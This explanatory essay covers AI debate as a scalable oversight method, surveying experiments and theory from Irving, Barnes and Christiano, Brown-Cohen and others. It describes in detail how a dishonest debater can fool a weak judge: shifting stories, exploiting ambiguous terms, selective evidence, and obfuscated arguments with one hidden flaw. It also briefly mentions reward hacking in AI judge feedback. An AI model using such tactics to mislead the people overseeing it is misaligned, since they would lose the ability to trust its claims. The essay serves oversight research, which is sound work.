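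Sometimes the judge can't look up the source. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning from AI judges' feedback, includes instructions for judging mathematics without a search engine or a calculator. The judge may accept standard undergraduate facts without proof. If a solution relies on a more advanced result and doesn't prove it in full, the judge must mark the solution incorrect, because the debater might have made the result up. This rule removes an easy way to cheat, but it also rejects correct answers that rest on real theorems, because the judge is partly deciding whether the debater has proved the answer rather than whether it is true.

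When nothing is hidden from the judge, the evidence a debater can't fake is what the judge works out independently, for instance by tracing a few lines of code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared five pairings of models on programming and logic tasks. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the judges' rate of verification fell by tens of percentage points when a critic took part. These judges could have checked for themselves, but they summarised what the critic said instead.

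### The digit experiment

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits shows how much depends on who chooses the genuine evidence. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection for testing image classifiers.

Irving and colleagues first trained two judges, both small neural networks, to recognise a digit from a few of its inked pixels, picked at random. One judge received six pixels and the other four. They then stopped training the judges and let the two players choose the pixels instead. The players weren't trained. Before each move, a search program tried thousands of ways the game might continue and used the judge to predict how each would end.

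| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, lie not fixed | Honest player wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The comparison with random pixels is fair, although the judge chose among ten digits there and between only two when the liar had named a lie. The honest player got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies, each in a separate game. If the pixels had been the same in every game, this would have been equivalent to the true digit coming first out of ten. The improvement therefore came from the choice of pixels, even though the liar chose half of them.

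Fixing the lie in advance helps because the honest player knows which wrong digit to rule out, and the liar can't change its story to fit what the judge has already seen. Suppose the liar calls a 4 a 1. The honest player reveals ink in the left arm of the 4, where a 1 has none. If the liar is committed to 1, that pixel counts against it for the rest of the game. If not, the liar can switch to 9, which has ink in the same place, and reveal pixels that suit a 9. The honest player has then wasted a move or even helped the liar.

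Moving second also helped the honest player more when the lie was not fixed. With four pixels and no fixed lie, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first, which is barely better than the result with random pixels. When the lie was fixed, moving second raised its win rate by only about three percentage points.

In debates conducted in words, an experimenter can extend the principle beyond the answers by holding both debaters to any detailed claims they make. A false side that can change its story from "sold" to "lost" to "stolen" is much harder to refute than one that has to stick to "sold".

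Making the dishonest player commit to its lie in advance didn't stop the judge from mistaking other digits for 8s and 9s, because the honest player still couldn't reveal a gap in the strokes. Nearly all the strokes of a 5 fit inside an 8, so almost every inked pixel of the 5 is also evidence for an 8. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were more scattered across the digits.

Quotations have a similar weakness, because they can show what a story contains but not what it leaves out. If the true answer is that a character never explains her decision, there is no sentence to quote. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that their human judges got wrong and found that in 26% of them, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations.

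Irving and colleagues had also trained the judge on pixels that nobody had selected, and it processed the players' pixels in the same way, without accounting for the possibility that a liar might have picked a pixel because it was misleading. They deliberately didn't train the judge alongside the players, since that would have required knowing the right answers during the game. A human judge can do better by asking why a debater chose one piece of evidence over another.

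### Genuine but selected

Ten equally large and equally careful trials have tested whether a medicine relieves migraines. Six found that it does and four found that it doesn't. The medicine does work, so Alice, who argues that it does, is the true side. Both debaters have read all ten reports and can't forge one.

If each debater may show three reports, Alice shows three that favour the medicine and Bob shows three that don't, so the judge sees a tie. If each may show five, Alice shows five but Bob has only four.

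Suppose trials of this kind reach the right conclusion 60% of the time and the judge starts out undecided. Each report multiplies the odds in favour of its conclusion by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A judge who read all ten would find two more reports for the medicine than against it, giving odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and a probability of about 69%. If each side may show only three reports, the judge stays at 50%. If each may show up to five, the judge sees five for the medicine and four against it, and reaches 60%.

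The judge can get from 60% to 69% by thinking about the report that Bob didn't show. Bob had a turn left and a reason to use it, so if the judge knows that there are ten trials and has seen nine, the tenth must favour Alice. Bob might use his last turn on something irrelevant, such as a trial of a different medicine, but this also shows that he has nothing better.

When each debater shows three reports, the judge can't make this kind of inference. Both have used every turn, so the judge knows only that each had at least three reports to show. The split could be seven to three in either direction. The limit produced the tie, so the judge would be wrong to conclude that the research is evenly balanced. More evidence makes this problem worse. If there were 6,000 reports for the medicine and 4,000 against, the judge would see a tie under any limit up to 4,000 each.

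A judge can infer something from evidence a debater didn't show only if the debater knew about the evidence, was allowed to show it, had room for it, and was good enough at debating to see that it would help. The last condition often fails. Khan and colleagues found that the true side had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. Often the debater didn't use a sentence in the story that proved the correct answer or disproved something the opponent had said. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were people, report a similar problem in 46% of their wrong verdicts. These percentages cover only debates that were judged wrongly, so they don't measure how often the inference fails overall. But a judge shouldn't assume that a debater who leaves a claim unanswered had no answer.

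With a single consultant, the judge can infer very little from missing evidence. If the judge asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and gets none, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong were ones in which the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A debate at least includes an opponent who has read the story and wants the judge to see that evidence.

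### A debate in which nobody can lie

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a mathematical model they call a feature debate. Debaters in this model can only reveal true facts, which separates the problem of selection from the problem of lying.

In this model, the world is an infinite list of facts, or features, *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂, …), each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to a question is the value of some function *f* of these features, also between 0 and 1. The debaters know the whole list. They give their answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ at the same time, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. A coin toss decides who starts.

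The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the outset and updates correctly on each revealed feature. The judge's final belief, written *f̂*, is the average value of *f* over all the worlds that fit what the debaters have revealed. The payoffs are

*u*₁ = |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, *u*₂ = −*u*₁.

If the judge ends at 0.7 and the debaters answered 0.8 and 0.3, the first debater gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the second gets −0.3. Each debater therefore scores higher by answering closer to the judge's final number, whether or not that number is correct.

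Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because they assume the judge can verify one feature. If a debater misreported a feature, the opponent would point it out, and the judge would check and penalise the liar. As in the cat game, this depends on the opponent noticing the lie.

In this model, a debater who gives the true answer does better than one who gives any other answer, if the debate is long enough. When the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the judge's belief then equals the true answer. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the judge can end up as far from the truth as possible.

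This happens most easily when one side has much more to prove. Suppose a ship is seaworthy only if all six plates of its hull are sound. All six are sound, so the true answer is 1. The judge thinks each plate is as likely to be cracked as sound, and each debater may reveal three features. Alice reveals three sound plates. Bob reveals the colour of the funnel, the captain's age and the name of the port, none of which is relevant. Three plates remain unknown, so the judge gives the ship a ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛ probability of being seaworthy. If Alice answered 1 and Bob answered ⅛, Bob wins by ⅞.

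Bob can see the whole ship, and showing one cracked plate would have won him the debate. He talked about the funnel instead, which is strong evidence that no plate is cracked. A sensible person would make this inference, but the judge in the model never does, because *f̂* depends on what the debaters revealed but not on why they chose to reveal it. A judge who considered their reasons could work out that the ship is seaworthy, as long as Bob has inspected every plate.

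The ten migraine trials are a milder case, in which each fact is a separate piece of evidence for one side or the other. Kovařík and Carey show that the judge's error then depends on how much evidence each debater left unused. After three reports each, Alice has three left and Bob has one, so the judge's belief is off by two reports' worth of evidence. If the debaters show their strongest evidence first, the judge may also be able to stop early. Suppose Bob's latest report moved the judge only slightly and he has two turns left. Those turns can gain him at most twice that amount, so if he is further behind than that, he can't win.

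Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if it makes a big difference who speaks first, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. The digit game without a fixed lie is an example. But a debate where the order doesn't matter may not favour the truth either. The order makes no difference in the debate about the ship, and the judge still gets it badly wrong.

As Kovařík and Carey acknowledge, debaters in the model can't make general claims, which matter a great deal in real debates. In ordinary language, Alice could say that all six plates are sound and challenge Bob to name a cracked one. He would have to pick a plate, which the judge could inspect, or concede. She could also say that six of the ten trials favour the medicine, and if Bob disagreed, he would have to say which of the six she had misread.

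### What to check in a quotation

In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the human judges who responded said they mostly used quotations to decide. Labeling a quotation as verified can give a judge too much confidence, because the label shows only that the words are in the text.

In an invented story, Mara burns a map, and two debaters argue over whether she sold it or burned it. The false side quotes the words "Mara sold the map to the innkeeper", and the program finds them in the story and marks them verified. The judge can be sure that the debater didn't make them up.

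But the full sentence is "Tom told everyone that Mara sold the map to the innkeeper, though he had been asleep all evening." The quotation is genuine, but it reports a rumour that the story gives reason to doubt. A judge who can't read the story should ask who is speaking, whether that person was in a position to know, and what comes just before and after. The true side can answer by quoting the rest of the sentence. An experimenter could also have the program show the whole sentence automatically, although this would count toward the limit on how much the judge may see.

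The false side then tries another verified quotation: "The innkeeper counted forty coins into Mara's hand." This one is a complete sentence, and the narrator is reliable. But Mara had also sold the innkeeper a horse that morning. The quotation proves that he paid her, which the true side never denied. The dispute is about what he paid for.

The judge can test this by asking how likely the sentence would be under each answer. We would expect the innkeeper to pay Mara equally whether she sold him the map or burned it and sold him only the horse, so the sentence barely helps the judge choose between the two answers. A sentence about a corner of parchment among the ashes in Mara's fireplace would help much more, because that would be an odd thing to find if the map had gone to the innkeeper.

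## Narrowing the dispute to a claim the judge can check

The dispute about Mara's map depended on a single event, so one well-chosen sentence could nearly settle it. Harder questions depend on many claims, and the judge can't check them all. But the debaters can keep dividing such a question until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.

The list 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8, 5 adds up to 44. Alice claims that the sum is 46, Bob disagrees, and the judge has time for only a few small additions.

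1. Alice must give a sum for each half of the list, and the two must add up to 46. She says that 3, 9, 4 and 7 make 23, which is true, and that 6, 2, 8 and 5 also make 23, when they really make 21.
2. Bob picks the second half.
3. Alice must now split that half in the same way. She says that 6 and 2 make 8, which is true, and that 8 and 5 make 15.
4. Bob picks 8 and 5. The judge adds them, gets 13 and rules against Alice.

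Alice could have put the error somewhere else or spread it over both halves, but she couldn't have avoided it, because the correct half-sums don't add up to 46. If she had claimed 44, she could have given correct sums at every step, and Bob would have had no false claim to pick.

The judge did three additions (23 + 23, 8 + 15 and 8 + 5) instead of seven. The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. For 1,048,576 numbers, the judge needs 20 additions instead of more than a million.

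However, the method relies on Bob picking the false half each time. If he had picked the first half, the judge would have found nothing wrong with it and accepted 46. Guessing would have led him to the false pair only one time in four.

Narrowing the dispute also relies on the debaters sticking to one line of argument. In the vacation example, Alice can defend Alaska by saying that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice instead says "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues think she should lose, because she has given up defending Alaska. They admit that this rule would be odd in a human discussion, where people learn from each other, but they have in mind fully trained debaters, who should use their best arguments from the start.

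### What debate can do in theory

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any question in the class PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a question twice as long takes eight times as many steps, the power is three. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". In exponential time, each extra symbol in the question might double the work. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

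The proof follows the turns of the debate. Write *H* for the judge's procedure and *q* for the question. A judge with no help can answer only what *H* can work out from *q*. If one adviser supplies a statement *x*, the judge can answer any question of the form "Is there an *x* that passes the check *H*(*q*, *x*)?" These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply, the question becomes whether some *x* survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds a layer:

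∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀, so Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true. Complexity theorists already knew that every question in PSPACE can take this form with a polynomial number of turns, which completes the proof. They also believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE contains many questions outside NP.

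Suppose someone asks how many primes there are below a number with 100 digits. There are too many to count one by one. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If the first total is wrong, she must have miscounted at least one of the halves, and Bob says which. They repeat this with that half, and after about 330 halvings the range contains a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract the totals and test whether that last number is prime, which a computer can do quickly.

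Irving and colleagues are right to call these arguments "analogies only". The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is false. It also replaces the human judge, who might get tired, misread a statement or hope that one side will win, with a procedure that has none of these weaknesses. And in arithmetic, "8 + 5" means the same thing throughout the debate, while the meaning of an ordinary sentence can shift.

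### Debates between people about physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried to make such debates work with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short physics problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate, because they thought honesty should have an obvious advantage and not just a statistical one.

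In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters. This format didn't work reliably, even though the judges were capable and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on each debate.

Part of the trouble was that debaters could evade questions. In one debate, the true side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The false side pretended to be confused to gain time, answering "What do you mean by the density varying?" and adding a question of its own. Judges struggled to track which questions a debater had answered, and the debaters often repeated the most convincing part of their case instead of focusing on where they disagreed.

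The false side could also win by controlling how the judge thought about the problem. It would break the problem down in a misleading way, then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. A judge who checked the claims one at a time would not catch the error. The debate tended to go worse when the true side spent its turns attacking this argument than when it made a positive case of its own.

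The team responded with stricter formats, in which the debaters wrote at the same time and each had to present their own case and attack the other's. But once the debaters had to focus on one claim, they could argue about what it meant.

Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a full tub of water, and the air escapes. The false side argues that the iceberg now sinks lower, so its displacement increases and water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water an object pushes aside, but it isn't clear whether "the iceberg" includes the air.

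Suppose the ice weighs 9 kilograms, so it floats by displacing 9 litres of water. Before the air escapes, 7 litres of ice and a 2-litre air bubble are below the surface. Afterwards, water fills the bubble and the ice sinks until 9 litres of it are below the surface. The ice alone now displaces 2 litres more than before, but the water level hasn't changed, because the ice and air together also displaced 9 litres at the start.

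| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and any air inside it | No | Yes |
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |

The false side needs "yes" in both columns, and neither meaning has both. But if the true side denies that the displacement increases, the false side can say it meant the ice alone. If the true side denies that the water spills over, the false side can say it meant the ice and the air.

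The true side can try to explain the trick in the few characters it has, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The judge can't just rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because with so little space the true side will be ambiguous too. Narrowing makes the problem worse because it separates a claim from the surrounding text that helps show what it means. Displacement is a fairly simple idea, and the team expected more trouble with concepts less familiar to the judge.

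### Objections and cross-examination

By the end of 2019, the team thought these rules were the most promising:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. At the same time, each writes an argument of two to four smaller claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater may object to the other's argument. An objection can be about one of the smaller claims or about how they fit together.
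3. A debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it. If the debater concedes, the objection becomes part of its own argument. If it challenges, it is staking the debate on the objection being wrong.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round under the same rules. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate.
5. When there are no challenged objections left, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the final round and uses the earlier ones only for context.

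(The judge also assumes that at least one debater is honest, which matters more for the verdict than for the narrowing.)

The fourth step serves the same purpose as picking half of the list. The team made the test harder by letting the false side choose which challenged objection to pursue, so the true side had to be ready to win on any of them.

In one example, the debaters disagree about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the false side claims nine. The debaters narrow the dispute to the primes up to 10, where the false side counts five instead of four. It counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

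If "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the only prime in that range is 7, so the count of two is wrong. If it includes 5, the count is right, but the false side has counted 5 twice, so the total is wrong. As with the iceberg, the false side wants to see which part the true side attacks before choosing a meaning.

Cross-examination prevents this. When a debater makes a claim, the experimenter saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, and show the judge its answer. The opponent may ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show. In the prime example, the true side asks what "between" means and learns that the range leaves out 5. It then attacks the count of two and wins.

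In the iceberg debate, the true side asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice and air or only to the ice. There are two main outcomes:

- The copies answer consistently. If they say "only the ice", the true side can point out that more displacement by the ice needn't make the water spill over. If they say "the ice and air", it can point out that the air escaped and didn't sink. Either way, the answer tells the true side which claim to attack.
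- The copies give different answers. The true side shows these to the judge, who can see that the false side has no fixed meaning in mind.

A copy might also refuse to answer or reject both options. Barnes and colleagues hoped the true side could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the judge that its opponent was being evasive.

A judge should still be careful with inconsistent answers. One commenter on *Writeup* considered a rule that a debater loses if its answers differ. A debater could exploit this rule by asking something so obscure and irrelevant that even an honest opponent might answer it differently each time.

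Human debaters can't be copied, so they need a substitute. If an answer surprises the opponent, the opponent can go back to where the claim first appeared and replay the debate from there. Debaters have to do this in good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise go back repeatedly.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. No judge could read such a proof, but copies of a debater that can't coordinate their answers are in effect committed to all of it. Training might be harder, though, because a debater has to agree with other copies of itself while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is usually a copy too. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium. They say cross-examination seems to help in practice, which is weaker than saying judges reached the 90% target.

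Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists more fixes that the researchers made later. To deal with misleading arguments made of true claims, each round includes the extra question of whether its claims support the answer. The true side can narrow the debate to this question when it can't find a false claim. Debaters also give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next, so that the false side can't keep returning to the same point.

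Another repair deals with uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The true side says 98% and the false side says 99.99%. If the judge waits for the outcome and picks whoever's estimate was closer, the false side wins 98% of the time. The debaters therefore receive a score that drops sharply when they are confident and wrong, and they try to maximise this score instead of their number of wins.

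### When neither debater can find the flaw

All these rules help a true side that knows where its opponent went wrong, but it may not know. Elizabeth Barnes discovered this when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction the water would go equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine.

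For the false side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster, provided that its height doesn't change and no energy is lost. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure than the other and would therefore squirt water farther. When she went back to arguing for the true side, she was fairly sure that something was wrong with this argument but couldn't say what.

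The judge might still have sided with her, since the point about perpetual motion is simple and convincing. But the judge would have been comparing two whole arguments, and the team doubted that judges could keep doing this on subjects they didn't understand.

An obfuscated argument is so large or confusing that even a debater who knows it is wrong can't find the flaw. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob can repeatedly halve the argument, but each time he has to guess which half contains the false step. After ten halvings, one step is left, and the probability that it is the false one is (½)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If it isn't, the judge checks a correct step and sides with Alice.

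Bob could avoid guessing by reading all 1,024 steps, but an argument that takes forty halvings has more than a trillion steps, too many for him to read. Guessing works better if a few false steps aren't enough to make the conclusion fail. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,024 steps are false, then when it does fail, checking a random step finds an error about one time in ten.

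Barnes and Christiano describe a way to build an argument with exactly one hidden flaw. To defend any claim *P*, Alice picks a statement *B* that neither debater can settle, with about an even chance of being true. She then makes two claims:

- If *B*, then *P*.
- If the claim above is true, then *P*.

Together these imply *P*. In formal logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if *P* is true, both of Alice's claims are true. If *P* is false, exactly one of them is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether *B* is true. Alice then defends each claim the same way, using a new statement. After ten rounds, the full argument has 1,024 claims, and if *P* is false, only one of them is false.

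In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the false side looked for smaller claims that were probably true if its answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if its answer was wrong. The claims also had to sound like something an honest debater would say. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the false side could find such claims for every physics question they were studying.

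A judge who looks for lies may find none, because Alice doesn't know which step is false either. She may know that her conclusion is wrong but still have good reason to believe each individual step.

The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments. Suppose Alice's answer is right and needs 1,024 steps to support it. Bob says the argument contains a mistake he can't find, which is also what he would say about an obfuscated argument. Believing Alice in such cases would let obfuscated arguments win, while believing Bob would make sound but complicated arguments lose.

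A commenter suggested that the debaters could argue about whether a particular argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may suspect an argument because they have solved many similar problems and this approach feels messy, and a debater can't easily prove a feeling like that step by step.

A computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, even if nobody can find its factors. Alice could still argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. Bob would know that she was wrong about some range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since the judge may understand that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They worry more about arguments like those in the physics debates, where they saw no such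 difference in difficulty.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. This shrinks the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the questions with proofs short enough to write out in full and check quickly, with some random choices allowed. Barnes and Christiano add that debaters who can check that many steps could write out their whole proofs and let a trained model look for mistakes.

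### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this problem by keeping the opponent but requiring Alice to write out every step of her argument. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has 1,024 steps, Bob reads them all, so he no longer has to guess.

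This kind of debate is called "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

People don't always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether published studies show that caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would say its method is clearly flawed. Bob disputes this, so the judge asks a group of people. Alice wins if the share who say the method is clearly flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

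Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires a limit, *K*, on their effect. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion may change by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*² but not with the number of steps.

That number can still be very large. With *K* = 1 and the published constants, the protocol requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. The proof only requires that the number not grow as the argument gets longer, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that the number would be small enough to collect in practice.

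The theorem also covers only arguments that a sufficiently patient person could check from beginning to end. An AI system may have learned something that it can't put in this form, or the full argument may be too long to write even if its length is polynomial. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements very accurately. Because the protocol treats human judgement as the standard of truth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people answer some of the questions incorrectly.

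In later work, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how little the judge has to read. They represent a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for that gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The total is

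log₂ *s* + 3.

For 1,024 gates this is 13 bits, far fewer than the number Alice wrote down.

The number of bits a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every question in PSPACE/poly, and for no others. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information for each length of question. This growth is close to the minimum, because a judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits when the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question.

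Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question a million bits long needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This looks too optimistic, because 20 is roughly log₂ 1,000,000, the minimum for a question of that length. By their general formula, a circuit with a million gates may need up to 23 queries and one with a trillion gates up to 43, which is still very few.

But the result doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong gate. The count also leaves out how hard each query is. A person can check one gate in a second, but one step of a physics argument may take an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the number of queries stays small when debaters have limited power or when the questions involve human values. Nobody has shown that debates between real language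 models follow the same pattern.

### Making Alice find the error

Writing out the whole argument gives up much of the benefit of narrowing. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep the narrowing without requiring Bob to know where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice must then show that his estimates are wrong.

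1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice earns more if his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the error. If she named the wrong direction, she loses points.
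4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the second and third steps with it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice uses the argument with 1,024 steps, one of which is false. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not where the flaw is. He says that exactly one half of the argument contains the flaw, so each half has a 50% chance of being correct. Alice picks a half, and Bob gives each of its halves a 75% chance of being correct. The chance he gives rises to 87.5% at the next level and to 99.9% for the single step left after ten halvings.

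Each set of estimates is consistent with the one before, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. At the end she can say that 99.9% is too low. Leaving aside the protocol's weights for different rounds, she gains about 0.001 points if the step is true, which it usually is, but loses almost a whole point if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so Bob has answered an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

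But Bob could use the same estimates against a true argument. Suppose all 1,024 steps are correct, and Bob again says that the conclusion is false but that every final step has a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice knows the conclusion is true, but whichever step she shows the judge, Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she earns very little for being right.

The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ (rho). If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of changing.

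Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. For her claim to be false, at least 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 4% chance of being false, even if the errors tend to occur together, so ρ is 4. But if Alice has a proof with 400 steps that must all be correct, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to be wrong, so ρ is 400.

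If Alice's argument isn't stable, Bob can still defeat it when it's false, but she may also lose when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the safer mistake, and that we should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many imprecise human judgements all being exactly right. They suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs, which often do depend on every step, and using debate for less exact claims.

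The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. An earlier version defined stability by how likely one part was given the others, when it should have used each part's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the mistake.

The corrected theorem still doesn't show that training would produce a good estimator. It proves that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the procedure for building him uses the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The computing power he needs also depends heavily on how many parts Alice may use at each step. In the published bound, going from two parts to ten multiplies it by more than 80 million.

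The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if she can answer every smaller question that her argument raises, so it doesn't cover knowledge that she can't break down in this way. Under the guarantee, a debater who answers truthfully should earn more on average over many debates, but the payoff in any one debate may still favour the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

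If an argument's conclusion holds despite some mistakes, the judge may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. They have one system prove its answer to the judge instead, using methods from cryptography. Some of their protocols work for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong, so the judge can check a sample of those judgements instead of all of them.

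Chen and colleagues acknowledge an existing proof that this can't work for every computation. If the answer depends on all of a million human judgements being right, a sample will probably miss the one that is wrong. An opponent who knows where the mistake is can point to it, which remains the best reason to have a second debater.

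## The rule for reaching a verdict

When a debater exposes a mistake, the judge still has to decide what the mistake means. If Alice gets one sum wrong, she may deserve to lose the whole debate, or she may have slipped on a point that doesn't affect her answer. The judge needs a rule for this, and there are six main candidates:

- Most useful truth: the winner is the debater who said the most useful true thing.
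- Likelier answer: vote for the answer that now seems more likely to be true.
- Unanswered claims stand: a statement counts as right if nobody opposes it and wrong if someone refutes it, unless someone refutes the refutation, and so on.
- First falsehood loses: the first debater to say something that the judge comes to think is false loses. If nobody does, vote for the likelier answer.
- One honest debater: assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. A debater who is caught lying or misleading therefore loses, and anything that both debaters accept is true.
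- Time remaining: if nobody challenges a statement, assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time left. If no time is left, make a best guess.

Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, sets three requirements for a good rule. Debaters who play as well as possible must end up telling the truth. Debaters who are still learning must get useful feedback, or they may never reach that point. A person, perhaps with some coaching, must be able to follow the rule both early in training, when the debaters argue badly, and late in training, when they argue well.

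A good test is the debate about the sum of 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8 and 5, in which the debaters split the list into smaller and smaller parts. The judge can add only two numbers at a time and has time for only a few additions. Alice claims the total is 46, and Bob correctly claims it is 44.

### Voting for the better answer

Irving and colleagues' example of an instruction, "the most useful true thing", is a sensible goal, but it doesn't help the judge with the list. Alice can say that the first four numbers add up to 23, which is true and useful. Bob can say that the last four don't, which is also true, and more useful because it shows where Alice went wrong. A judge who can't add up four numbers doesn't know whether either statement is true, let alone which is more useful.

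A judge would have to weigh new information against an exposed mistake. Irving and colleagues expect nearly perfect debaters' behaviour to depend on how much the judge values each.

Voting for the answer that is probably true seems more practical, since judges only have to report what they believe. Demski thinks this rule gives the debaters poor feedback, though it would be ideal if it worked.

Early in training, the debaters make so many mistakes that the judge has no reason to believe what they say about either half of a list. Suppose Bob gets Alice to split her total twice, until she claims that 8 and 5 make 15. The judge adds them and gets 13. The judge now knows that Alice was wrong about two of the eight numbers, but still doesn't trust the debaters' claims about the other six. The total could be 44, 46 or something else. The judge's opinion barely moves, so Bob gets almost no reward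 and has little reason to learn to split lists. If the judge stays this suspicious, even perfect debaters can't help, because they can only offer more sums that the judge doesn't believe.

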